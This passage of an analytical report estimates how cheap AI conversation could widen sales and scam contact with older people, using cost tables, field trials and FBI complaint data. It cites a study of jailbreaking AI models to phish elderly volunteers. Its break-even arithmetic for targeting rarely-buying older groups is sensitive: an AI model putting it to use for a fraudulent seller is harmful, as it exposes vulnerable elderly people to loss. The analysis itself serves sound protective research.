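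Low-level staff also found the victims. They sent large numbers of opening messages, asked about work, family and investment experience, and dropped anyone who seemed poor, slow to reply or doubtful. American openers and Toyota Shoji's telephone ladies collected much the same information. Once a victim trusted them, the low-level staff had to hand the conversation to a senior colleague.

| Stage | Who did it in older practices | Who does it in scam compounds | Where people are still needed |
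|---|---|---|---|
| Finding buyers | List brokers, seminar mailings, telephone ladies | Low-level staff sending mass messages | Little, if the seller has contact details |
| First contact | Fronters, openers | Low-level staff | Little for text; some for visits and events |
| Building trust | Home visitors, seminar hosts, openers | Low-level staff, over weeks or months | Meetings in person; some supervision |
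| Closing | Closers, advisers | Senior specialists | Large, regulated or difficult sales |
| Taking payment | Card processors, office staff | Senior staff and money launderers | Little in lawful online sales; moving stolen money |
| Keeping the customer | Reloaders, senior colleagues | Senior staff asking for more | Difficult complaints and refusals |

The last column is a judgement based on this evidence. Ordinary online sales need the fewest people. In Tannenbaum's trial on retail, travel and service websites, the AI could search the catalogue, put an item in the basket, start a booking and pass the customer to a person. On the three financial advisory sites, it explained services and booked consultations but recommended no products, so a human adviser had to close the sale. Annuity sellers would probably need a similar arrangement, because the sale usually requires a licensed agent.

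The compounds had not automated the whole process either. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said staff used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. Syndicates were automating first contact and early trust-building, but nobody reported an AI handling all of the trust-building stage. Insiders said closing was too important to leave to AI, since one mistake could waste weeks of work. They were judging the risk with the models of 2024 and 2025, and their view could change quickly if a syndicate found that automated closing worked.

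The share of wages a seller would save is also smaller than the share of workers it would replace. If each of the senior 13% costs five times as much as a low-level worker, replacing the other 87% would cut the wage bill by about 57%.

A human closer raises the break-even rate only slightly, because the seller pays for the closer's time only when someone is nearly ready to buy. Suppose AI handles everything up to closing at six cents a contact, and a closer who costs $50 an hour spends an hour with each prospect and sells to one in five. The closer then costs $250 per sale, which reduces a $1,000 margin to $750 and raises the break-even rate from 0.006% to 0.008%. The number of closers does limit sales, though, since one closer working 2,000 hours a year at this rate would make 400 sales.

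### What a conversation costs

In Tannenbaum's trial, a text sales chat on the websites cost $3.40 with human staff, $0.14 with a general-purpose frontier model (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) and $0.06 with Javo, a smaller model that his company had tuned on sales conversations. The human figure is the full hourly cost of a member of staff divided by the number of conversations they handle per hour, so $3.40 could mean someone who costs $34 an hour and handles ten conversations in that time. The AI figures cover running and monitoring the model.

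Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that sells Javo, so he has an interest in showing a large gap between human and AI costs. Other prices suggest that his figures are about right. Retell AI's *Full Transparency*, the price list of a company that rents out automated agents, lists prices of 0.2 to 2.1 cents per chat message for models that are now fairly old. At those prices, eight messages, the median length of a Javo conversation, would cost between 2 and 17 cents. Human telephone calls cost somewhat more than $3.40, based on separate wage data covered below.

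The six cents leaves out the cost of training the model, which was small. Training took 2,240 hours of AI chip time. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, this comes to $5,600, or just over one cent for each of the 452,000 conversations Javo held in the trial. Collecting the 4.6 million conversations used for training must have cost far more, and the cost for a seller without such a collection would be closer to the 14-cent figure.

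The estimate for telephone calls needs more assumptions: that payroll taxes and other employment costs add 30% to the median telemarketing wage of $17.04 an hour, and that a caller gets through five six-minute conversations in an hour. Each conversation then costs $4.43 in labour, or $3.38 at the wages of the lowest-paid tenth and $6.29 at those of the best-paid tenth.

For the AI version, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* gives a price of $0.05 a minute for the voice model that the company released to developers in September 2026. This pays for listening and speaking, while a separate model does the reasoning. OpenAI's *Realtime costs* explains that the charge runs for the whole session, including silences. In its 90-second example, the voice costs 7.5 cents and the reasoning costs 2 cents, for a total of 9.5 cents. The table scales that example up to six minutes. It uses Retell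 AI's charges for the telephone line and for each number dialled, and assumes ten attempts to reach one person.

| Cost of one six-minute call | Human caller | AI caller |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | $4.43 | $0.30 for the voice, $0.08 for the reasoning |
| Telephone line at $0.015 a minute | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Ten attempts at $0.005 each | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Total | $4.57 | $0.52 |

AI therefore cuts the cost of a telephone call by a factor of about nine, and that of a text chat by a factor of 24 to 57. Retell AI's all-in price of $0.07 to $0.31 a minute, which dates from when models were older, would put the call between $0.42 and $1.86. An AI call costs tens of cents, while a text chat costs only a few. This difference matters for older consumers who are easier to reach by telephone than on a website.

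Building trust over weeks costs more than either. Gressel and colleagues used an AI model to write sample romance-baiting dialogues, which experts checked. The dialogues ran 30 to 50 turns a day for seven days. At 40 turns a day, that is 280 messages. At the average cost per message in Tannenbaum's trial, they would cost about $106 with human chat staff, $6.50 with the frontier model and $2 with the tuned one. If each sale has a margin of $1,000, the seller would have to sell to one person in nine to cover the cost of human staff, but only one in 150 to cover the cost of the frontier model. These figures are rough, partly because an AI model has to process more text as the conversation gets longer.

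Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI. This can be true even if AI is cheaper than workers on American wages. A worker who completes ten conversations an hour matches the 14-cent model at a cost of $1.40 an hour, and the six-cent model at 60 cents an hour. People held by force in a compound and paid little beyond food and a bed could cost less than that, especially as each handles dozens of conversations at once. The insiders were also describing AI prices from 2024 and 2025, which have since fallen.

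Sellers also pay for things that AI doesn't make cheaper, such as the names on lead lists. If a name still cost the $1 or so that Gould paid, an AI chat would cost $1.06 per contact, and the break-even rate at a $1,000 margin would be 0.106%, about 18 times the rate for the conversation alone. The rate for a human chat would rise from 0.34% to 0.44%. The price of a lead list can therefore matter much more to a seller who uses AI than the price of the AI. Expected penalties also add to the cost of each contact. A one in 10,000 chance of a $5,000 fine adds 50 cents, which is about 11% of the cost of a $4.57 telephone call but eight times the cost of the cheapest chat.

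### How fast the AI cost is falling

The research group Epoch AI tracks the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score on a test. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate that this price has fallen about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter, over the past five years. For example, answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost 30 cents in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

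The cost of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after that level first appears, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a decline of five- to tenfold a year. It also cites other researchers' estimates, which range from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test.

The slower end seems more appropriate for sales conversations. Models have been able to chat about products for some time, so the period of rapid decline may have passed, and Epoch AI found the fastest falls on mathematics tests, which have little to do with selling. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. If costs fell 4.7-fold a year, a six-cent conversation would cost 1.3 cents a year later, provided that the cost of monitoring fell as fast as the cost of the model. Monitoring costs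 won't fall that fast if the monitoring involves people.

Telephone calls have a higher minimum cost than chats because the line and the dialling, which come to 14 cents in the table, are not AI costs. Even with a free voice model, a call would cost more than twice as much as Javo's chat does today. Sellers could also spend some of the savings on better models or longer conversations, in which case the cost per contact would fall more slowly than the price of AI.

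### An example with four groups of older people

These costs matter most when selling to people who seldom buy. The example below divides one million older people into four groups, with a margin of $1,000 on each sale. All the figures except the costs per conversation are assumptions. Group A might be people who have bought something similar before, and Group D people who nearly always refuse.

| Group | People | Share who buy if contacted | Cost per sale, human staff ($3.40 a contact) | Cost per sale, frontier model ($0.14) | Cost per sale, tuned model ($0.06) |
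|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 2% | $170 | $7 | $3 |
| B | 90,000 | 0.5% | $680 | $28 | $12 |
| C | 400,000 | 0.05% | $6,800 | $280 | $120 |
| D | 500,000 | 0.005% | $68,000 | $2,800 | $1,200 |

A group is worth contacting when its cost per sale is under $1,000. The break-even rates are 0.34% with human staff, 0.014% with the frontier model and 0.006% with the tuned one. Human staff can profitably contact only Groups A and B. Either kind of AI makes Group C profitable as well. Group D falls just short even at six cents, but would become profitable below five cents. AI telephone calls at 52 cents have a break-even rate of 0.052%, so they would be slightly unprofitable for Group C.

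The example uses distinct groups to keep the arithmetic simple. A real population would vary continuously, so small changes in cost would add or remove some people rather than whole groups. The example also assumes that the seller can tell the groups apart and has one conversation with each person. It leaves out later purchases, expected penalties and the cost of names.

The most important assumption is that people and AI persuade the same share of each group. If the tuned model sold only half as well as human staff, its break-even rate would still be 0.006%, but only 0.025% of Group C would buy. The cost per sale there would double to $240, which would still leave a large profit. Group C would become unprofitable only if the model sold less than an eighth as well as people do.

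## Measuring whether AI sells as well as people

The example with four groups assumed that AI and human staff sell to the same share of people. That assumption can be replaced with a ratio, which is AI's conversion rate divided by a human seller's for the same product and the same kind of buyer. At a ratio of 0.5, AI makes one sale for every two that a human seller would make. Published tests imply ratios from about 0.6 to 3, but they used very different AI systems and asked people for very different things, and few participants were old.

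### What a fair test needs

A test should assign customers to AI or human staff at random. Otherwise, a company may give AI the customers it cares about least, and it can't tell from its ordinary sales records whether AI's results reflect its skill or the customers it was given. The test should also count everyone the seller tried to reach, including people who hung up or ignored the chat window. Suppose a seller assigns 1,000 people to AI and 1,000 to human staff. In the AI group, 100 people start a conversation and 10 buy. In the staff group, 50 start a conversation and 6 buy. AI made more sales, even though it sold to only 10% of the people it talked to and the staff sold to 12%.

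A test of whether AI sells as well as people should require buyers to give up something of value, because changing people's opinions is a poor guide to getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to UK adults about real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. A test that only asked people how convinced they felt could therefore rank sellers wrongly. Signing a petition is also a much smaller act than handing over savings.

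A comparison of AI and human sellers also has to measure whether sales last. Refunds and cancellations are easy to count, but regret can take much longer to appear. A test with a 30-day refund window would treat the 84-year-old's annuity as a successful sale.

The human sellers should also be the kind AI would replace, because AI will look better against untrained volunteers and worse against a firm's best salespeople. The trial should include enough buyers over 60, and ideally over 80, to report their results separately. No published trial seems to meet all of these requirements, and trials most often lack older buyers.

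### Telephone tests in which AI did worse

The largest test with human callers was in debt collection. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese online lender that telephones people who have missed a payment. Each month the lender randomly selected 10% of the customers who were late for the second time and still owed more than 300 yuan (about $42). A random half of them received AI calls until the fifth day after the due date and human calls from then on, while the other half received only human calls.

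Among people who answered a first call, 27.3% paid at least part of the debt that day after speaking to the AI, compared with 44.8% after speaking to a person, a ratio of about 0.6. But some of these people would have paid without a call. If 10% would have, the AI calls produced about 17 extra payers per 100 people and the human calls about 35, which lowers the ratio to 0.5.

About 44% of people who spoke to the AI promised to pay, compared with 65% of those who spoke to a person. Those who made a promise to the AI were also less likely to pay that day, with 34% doing so, compared with 54% of those who made one to a human caller. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine.

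After five days, the lender had recovered an average of 39% of each overdue payment in the AI group and 51% in the human group. Human callers then took over the AI cases, and the gap shrank to 0.8 percentage points by day 30 and 0.7 points after a year. Customers who first heard from the AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next 12 payments. When people made the first call, customers reached by a new employee or at a weekend repaid less at first but caught up within days.

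The lender also assigned its smallest debts, of 300 yuan or less, permanently to AI. Choi and colleagues compared debts just under that limit with debts just over it, which went to human callers by the sixth day. The share of the overdue amount recovered by AI was 9 percentage points lower after 30 days and about 5 points lower after a year. Even after subtracting the callers' salaries, which averaged around 5,000 yuan ($700) a month, the lender did better with people except on small debts.

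These results may not apply directly to sales, because a borrower has already agreed to pay and may feel ashamed of being late, while a stranger owes a telephone seller nothing. The moral pressure that helped the human collectors may therefore matter less in a first sale. It could matter more in later sales, because Gould's reloaders made friendly calls between purchases partly to create a sense of obligation.

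The AI was primitive by current standards. The calls were made in 2021 and 2022, before chatbots like ChatGPT were widely used. The system sorted the borrower's replies into seven categories and gave scripted responses in an easily recognisable machine voice. Its first answered calls lasted 28 seconds on average, compared with 47 seconds for human callers. The average borrower was 27, and the oldest in more than 22 million cases was 60.

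*Monologue vs. Dialogue* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 90,000 people in which a traditional recorded sales message drew an 18.43% higher response rate than an AI system that could hold a conversation. The AI therefore did about 84% as well as the recording. Both kinds of call were automated, so the trial does not show how AI compares with human callers, and it measured responses rather than purchases. The result does suggest that the ability to converse gave the telephone AI of the time no advantage. The content of the AI's calls mattered almost as much, since calls that stressed a product's practical benefits drew 16.59% more responses than calls that stressed enjoyment.

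Another test used a much better system but had no real customers. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) built a Thai-speaking sales agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions drawn from recordings of a company's best callers. An actor played the same three customers for the AI and for a human caller: one cooperative, one sceptical about the price and one with a complaint. Seven experienced evaluators scored the recordings on 22 criteria without knowing which caller was the AI.

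The AI did about as well as the human caller at introducing itself and describing the product. It was worse at pushing for a sale and answering objections, especially with the two difficult customers. The developers traced part of the problem to their instructions, which had not made clear that the goal was to book an appointment and had stressed politeness so much that the AI let customers ramble. After they rewrote the instructions and gave the model a little extra training, its scores on the two weak skills rose by about 20%. It still did slightly worse than the human caller in the hardest scenario. The test is small and the developers ran it on their own product, so it can't show how many sales a company would lose because of the remaining gap.

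### Tests in which AI matched or beat people

The trial closest to real selling is Tannenbaum's, which also supplied the chat costs used earlier. It ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026, and 20 of them already had staff answering live chat. These sites sold furniture, hotel stays, holiday rentals and beauty products. During staffed hours, the trial randomly showed visitors a chat window with either Javo, his company's AI sales agent, or the site's own staff. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those with Javo and 11.20% of those with staff went on to buy, book or become a sales lead. The ratio of the two rates is 1.0, with a confidence interval from 5% worse than the staff to 6% better.

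Tannenbaum's commercial interest in Javo is a serious concern, especially as he does not claim that the statistics were independently reviewed. The write-up is also inconsistent about the largest shortfall that would still count as matching the staff, giving 10% in its description of the design and 7% in its report of the result, though Javo meets both thresholds. Visitors chose whether to chat, and only the Javo window told them they would be talking to AI, so the people who chatted with Javo may have differed from those who chatted with staff.

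A more basic problem is that most people who bought after chatting would probably have bought anyway. Offering Javo raised the share of all visitors who bought by 8.0% compared with offering no agent. The trial's planners assumed that 2.2% of visitors would buy, so Javo added roughly 0.18 buyers per 100 visitors. About 8% of visitors chatted with it, and if 11% of those bought, that makes 0.89 buyers per 100 visitors. On these rough figures, chatting caused only about a fifth of the sales that followed a chat. The confidence interval for all sales therefore becomes a much wider range for the sales that the chats caused, with a ratio anywhere from about 0.75 to 1.3.

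Tannenbaum also found that Javo sold 21.6% more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in an identical chat window, which would put a good general-purpose model at about 80% of the staff's sales rate. But his revenue figures make this comparison hard to trust. Javo brought in 10.0% more revenue per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than GPT-5.2, which implies that adding GPT-5.2 cut revenue per visitor by about 6%. Bad advice could have put some buyers off, but only about 8% of visitors talked to GPT-5.2, which seems too few to explain the drop.

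By 30 days after the trial ended, customers had returned 4.0% of orders on sites with Javo and 4.1% on sites with no agent. Cancellations and complaints were also slightly lower with Javo. These are good signs for ordinary shopping. The site owners had agreed to the trial, and the agent could offer only approved terms and was instructed not to use false urgency or invented reviews. The trial therefore measured honest selling and doesn't show how much more an AI would sell by lying, although a version of Javo trained without the examples that taught it to respect such limits scored only slightly higher with artificial customers, at 7.13 out of 10 against 7.01.

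A second study of debt collection found the opposite of Choi and colleagues' result. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* describes two randomised field experiments at a loan collection firm, which specified which emotion its agents should show. AI collected 49% to 94% more than human staff when the emotion suited the borrower, which meant being positive with people who were slightly late and negative with people who were repeatedly late. This advantage was larger when the suitable emotion was negative. When the emotion was unsuitable, AI collected less than the staff because it followed the instruction rigidly.

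Whether borrowers could tell they were talking to a machine probably explains much of the difference in results. In the emotion experiments, the firm did not disclose that its callers were bots, whereas the Chinese lender's callers had obviously synthetic voices. The loan-renewal experiment by Luo and colleagues fits this explanation, since undisclosed bots sold as well as proficient staff but sold about 80% less when they identified themselves at the start. The journal's reference number for the emotion paper dates from 2024, so its bots probably predate the voice models of 2025.

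Gressel and colleagues, whose interviews with scam-compound workers appear above, also compared how well AI and people build trust. They asked volunteers recruited through a university to message two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024). On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) installed it for the AI and four (18%) for the human.

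The ratio of 2.5 is very uncertain. The strength of the statistical evidence depends on how many people agreed to both requests. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If none did, it would arise 18% of the time. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, while real romance scammers have months of practice and often work under threat. The AI seems to have done better partly because it was more attentive, and participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

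The best evidence that current AI can beat professionals comes from fundraising. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) hired 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, an increase 3.2 times as large. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and it persuaded donors to give more.

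About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate and could not detect any effect from either the AI or the canvassers. That matters little to someone making a single sale, but a seller like Gould, who profited from repeat purchases, would have to keep in touch with customers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that experienced salespeople might have done better than the people they tested. The canvassers were paid £140 an hour and had typically held around 10,000 conversations, but presumably few of those were by text.

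AI's lead was much smaller when it could not hold a conversation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared charity appeals written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with appeals written by people. In two experiments with about 650 participants each, people gave slightly more of a ten-cent bonus to the charities with AI-written appeals. The first experiment limited each appeal to 280 characters, so the AI could not do better by writing more.

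### What newer models change

Much of AI's lead over people in text may come from its longer messages. In separate experiments on political opinions by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write. The champion debaters it competed with averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over coached debaters disappeared.

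A telephone seller cannot use this advantage, because 294 words take about two minutes to say. A current AI on the telephone might therefore persuade about as well as a skilled person, but not three times as well. This argument is weaker for donations and sales than for opinions, because the most informative AI in the petition experiments was the least effective at getting signatures. AI may have won the fundraising test for some other reason that would also apply to speech.

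Newer voice models should remove the most obvious faults of the Chinese lender's system, because they can follow an unexpected answer and their voices are much harder to recognise as artificial. Better conversation might not fix the weak promises, though, if they were weak because people knew no human would be disappointed. The lender upgraded its AI several times, and the best upgrade raised collections over the first five days by 3 percentage points, a quarter of the gap with human callers. None of the telephone tests used a voice model as recent as the one OpenAI released in September 2026, so the effect of the latest improvements on telephone sales is mostly guesswork.

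General-purpose models also tend to omit some sales techniques unless instructed to use them. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 56 older replies by GPT models to people who clearly wanted to buy something, and found none that used phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In a small pilot with five made-up products, a model told to act as a sales representative proposed a concrete next step in all five cases, compared with two without that instruction. It chose the right product in three of the five cases either way. The Thai developers had a similar experience when they rewrote their instructions. A poor result from an AI with no particular instructions therefore underestimates what a seller could get from the same model.

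### What the tests show about older people

Very little of this evidence concerns people over 60. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested older people directly, but it measured clicks rather than sales. Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California and sent each person one to three deceptive emails written by AI. Twelve people clicked a link, which is 11% of the volunteers and 4.5% of the 268 emails sent. With so few clicks, the true share of similar volunteers who would click could be between about 6% and 18%.

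Clicking a link is much easier than sending money, and the link led to a page explaining the study, so nobody knows how many of the 12 would have gone further. One of them, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. The researchers sent no emails written by people, so the test shows that AI-written emails can get older people to click, but not whether they do so more effectively than emails written by people.

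*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a Japanese experiment that compared 74 people aged 65 to 83 with 56 students aged 19 to 28. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and then read arguments from ChatGPT against their own answer. About a third changed their answers. Older participants tended to do so more often than the students, and their ratings shifted significantly further in the version that involves pulling a switch. In the version that involves pushing a man off a footbridge, older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to change their answers.

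The experiment is some evidence that AI's arguments move older people more than younger people, and that cognitive decline adds to the effect even in people with no history of dementia. But the ratio of AI to human sales may not be higher for older people. Someone who finds it hard to resist a chatbot's argument may find it just as hard to resist a human caller's, in which case both conversion rates rise and the ratio stays the same. The experiment didn't include human arguments for comparison, and participants didn't have to spend money to change their answers about an imaginary trolley.

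Other evidence is indirect. In the field experiments in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), adding AI to online shops raised sales more among less experienced customers, a group that may include many older people. Returns and customer ratings were no worse. In the opinion experiments, AI had a statistically significant lead over people in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined, so it would be surprising if people outperformed AI among older participants, at least in text chats. However, all of those participants had chosen to take online surveys, which probably excludes most people with serious cognitive problems.

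Telephone calls are harder to judge. An older person might hang up on a machine more readily than a younger person would. The Chinese borrowers were about as likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds as on a person, but almost all of them were under 50 and knew that they owed money.

### Choosing values for high-value sales

The tests with a human comparison give these ratios:

| Test | AI system | What people had to do | AI result ÷ human result |
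|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Scripted voice bot, 2021–22 | Repay part of a debt the same day | 0.6, or 0.5 if 10% would have paid anyway |
| *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* | Undisclosed bot, probably 2024 or earlier | Repay a debt | 1.5 to 1.9 with a suitable emotion, below 1 otherwise |
| Gressel and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o | Install a free app | 2.5 |
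| Tannenbaum | Javo, version of April 2026 | Buy or book after a website chat | 1.0 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Give away part of a £1 bonus | 3.2 |

None of these tests resembles persuading an 80-year-old to put $50,000 into an annuity. They involved small amounts or money people already owed, and the website visitors had come to shop, unlike most people who receive a sales call.

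It is also unclear whether AI does better with people who are already inclined to buy or with people who are not. AI affected petition signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, but its lead over human persuaders on political opinions was larger among people who initially disagreed. If buying is more like signing a petition than changing a political opinion, the ratio could be lower in Groups C and D, which contain the people least likely to buy, than in Groups A and B.

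For a sale in which AI finds and prepares the buyer and a person closes, reasonable ratios of AI to human performance are 0.5 (low), 0.8 (middle) and 1.5 (high). The low value is the debt-collection result after allowing for people who would have paid anyway. It fits cases where older people distrust a machine's voice or the seller's system is outdated. The middle value is halfway between the debt-collection test's unadjusted 0.6 and Javo's 1.0. The high value is the bottom of the range in the emotion experiments. The ratios of 2.5 and 3.2 look too high for large sales, because agreeing to a free app or giving away part of £1 takes much less persuasion.

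These values are judgements, and a middle value of 1.0 would also be defensible, especially for text chats with 2026 models. No test covers an AI that closes a large sale alone. The low value is a sensible starting point for such sales, but the true figure could be well below it.

The choice matters more for some channels and buyers than for others. The next table shows the cost per sale for Groups C and D under each of the three values. That cost has to stay below the $1,000 margin. For simplicity, the table leaves out the closer's pay.

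| Group and channel | Low (0.5) | Middle (0.8) | High (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group C, text chat at $0.14 | $560 | $350 | $187 |
| Group C, telephone call at $0.52 | $2,080 | $1,300 | $693 |
| Group D, text chat at $0.06 | $2,400 | $1,500 | $800 |

Text chats with Group C make money at all three values, so uncertainty about AI's skill hardly matters there. Telephone calls to Group C and chats with Group D make money only at the high value, so a good trial with older people would be most useful for those cases.

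When human staff can already reach people at a profit, a seller who switches to a less persuasive AI loses sales. If a person sells to a share *r* of a group, each sale has a margin *m*, and a contact costs *h* with a person and *a* with AI, then AI is more profitable when the ratio of its sales rate to a person's is above 1 − (*h* − *a*)/(*rm*). If a chat costs $3.40 with a person and $0.14 with AI, the threshold is 0.84 for Group A, where 2% buy from a person, and 0.35 for Group B, where 0.5% do. At the low and middle values of the ratio, the seller would keep human staff for Group A and use AI for Group B.

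Larger sales raise these thresholds. At a margin of $10,000, AI would have to sell 98% as well as a person in Group A and 93% as well in Group B to be worth the switch. In Group C, where one person in 2,000 buys, the threshold is only 35%, so AI would be the better choice even at the low value. At that value, the seller could also profit from using AI in Group D. If the same shares of people bought, which is generous for such a large purchase, the seller would make about 10 cents per contact there after paying a closer $250 per sale, compared with a loss of about $2.90 per contact using human staff.

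## Estimating the change in scale

A seller whose conversations cost less can approach more people, but the extra people are the least likely to buy. The example of one million older people divided into four groups gives a rough idea of both effects.

With a margin of $1,000 per sale, the seller contacts Groups A and B if it uses human staff at $3.40 a conversation, and also contacts Group C if it uses the tuned AI model at $0.06 a conversation.

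| Seller | People contacted | Sales | Cost of contacts | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 100,000 | 650 | $340,000 | $310,000 |
| AI that sells equally well | 500,000 | 850 | $30,000 | $820,000 |
| AI that sells half as well | 500,000 | 425 | $30,000 | $395,000 |

With equally good AI, contacts grow fivefold but sales grow by only 31%. The 400,000 people in Group C produce 200 sales, the same number as the 10,000 people in Group A. If the price fell further, to below five cents a conversation, adding Group D would double the number of contacts again but add only 25 sales.

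Most of the extra profit comes from the $334,000 the seller saves on the 100,000 people it was already contacting. New customers in Group C add $176,000. A seller may therefore automate even when AI persuades less well than staff. If AI sells half as well, the seller loses $325,000 in margins from Groups A and B but saves $334,000 in staff costs, so its profit from them stays about the same. Group C still adds $76,000.

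In this example, replacing all the staff increases profit if AI sells at least 40% as well as they do, but it increases total sales only if AI sells at least 76% as well. Between those two values, the seller earns more and makes sales approaches to five times as many people, but fewer people buy than before. If AI sells half as well as staff, keeping staff only for Group A would bring 525 sales and a profit of about $462,000, and the staff would handle a tenth as many contacts as before.

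Telephone selling changes much less. At 52 cents a call, an equally good AI would lose a little money on Group C, so the seller would keep calling the same 100,000 people. Its profit would rise from $193,000 to $598,000, but the number of calls and sales would stay the same.

### What the example leaves out

The example allows one contact per person, but real sellers often come back. Suppose each further contact is half as likely to produce a sale as the one before. Human staff could profitably contact Group A three times and Group B once, for 120,000 contacts and 800 sales. AI could profitably contact Group A nine times, Group B seven times and Group C four times, for 2.3 million contacts and about 1,670 sales. Repeated contact therefore raises the estimate for AI sales to about twice the human figure, and raises the estimate for AI contacts far more, to about 19 times.

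YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.1 Billion Robocalls in May* (2026) describes a recent campaign of over 30 million calls about health plans in a month, made from more than 3,000 numbers. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, thinks the campaign may be legal because the recipients may have given their details to insurance comparison websites. Consumers complained of several calls a day and of callers who ignored requests to stop.

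Spending longer building trust could raise the estimate most. By the earlier calculation, a week of chatting costs about $106 with human staff and $2 with the tuned model. If that week made everyone five times as likely to buy, sellers using human staff would still lose money on it, even in Group A. Sellers using AI could profitably spend a week on each person in Groups A, B and C and make 4,250 sales, 6.5 times the human total. No good evidence supports the assumed fivefold increase, and scam compounds that use forced labour can already afford long conversations. But for sellers who pay ordinary wages, longer conversations are the most likely way for AI to increase sales several times over.

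New sellers raise the number of contacts much more than the number of sales. Gould's telephone bill alone was at least $40,000 a month. The Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) reports that criminals can now buy scam software for as little as $20 and subscribe to a chatbot built for fraud for $200 a month. If new sellers only competed for the same buyers, they could keep entering until the total cost of contacts equalled the total margin on sales. In the example, $650,000 in margins would pay for about 190,000 human contacts, while $850,000 would pay for 14 million AI contacts, or 28 for each person in Groups A, B and C.

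The estimate falls slightly if AI screens people and human closers make the sales. A closer who costs $250 per sale would reduce the AI seller's profit from $820,000 to about $608,000. Group C would remain profitable, so the seller would still contact 500,000 people. The 850 sales would take 4,250 hours of closers' time, compared with about 10,000 hours for human staff who handle ten conversations an hour. A seller that couldn't find enough closers would have to stop earlier.

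People who stop answering also lower the estimate. *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), an AP-NORC poll from June 2026, found that people aged 60 and over were more likely than younger adults to encounter suspected scams every day. If growing suspicion halved every seller's conversion rate, the AI seller would make 425 sales and earn $395,000. A seller with human staff would have to give up Group B and would earn only $66,000 from Group A. Suspicion caused by automated selling could therefore drive out honest sellers who employ people before it drives out automated sellers.

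### What complaints reveal about AI

The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That was 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses. People over 60 filed 3,143 of these complaints and lost $352 million, which is 4.5% of their total losses. They lost an average of about $112,000 per AI-related complaint, nearly three times their average across all complaints. Investment fraud accounted for 71% of AI-related losses across all ages.

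These counts depend on victims noticing AI and mentioning it, and many cannot. A victim may never learn that a chatbot wrote a fluent message or translated it for the scammer. Staff in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied used chatbots to translate every day. Many victims don't even know they are being defrauded. The Senate committee reports that the FBI warned more than 8,100 people caught up in cryptocurrency scams, and that 77% of them had not realised they were being scammed.

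Email gives some idea of the size of the undercount. *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony to the Senate committee by the Consumer Federation of America's director of AI and privacy, cites Columbia University researchers' finding that AI now writes half of all spam (Winters, 2026). Yet only 803 of the 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI (0.4%) mentioned AI. Spam and phishing differ, but the gap is too large for that to be the main explanation.

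The count may also include some complaints where the scammer advertised AI but didn't use it to persuade. Winters describes investment frauds that promise profits from an AI trading system, and a victim of one might well mention AI even if a person did all the selling. This overcount is probably smaller than the undercount, though it could matter for investment fraud.

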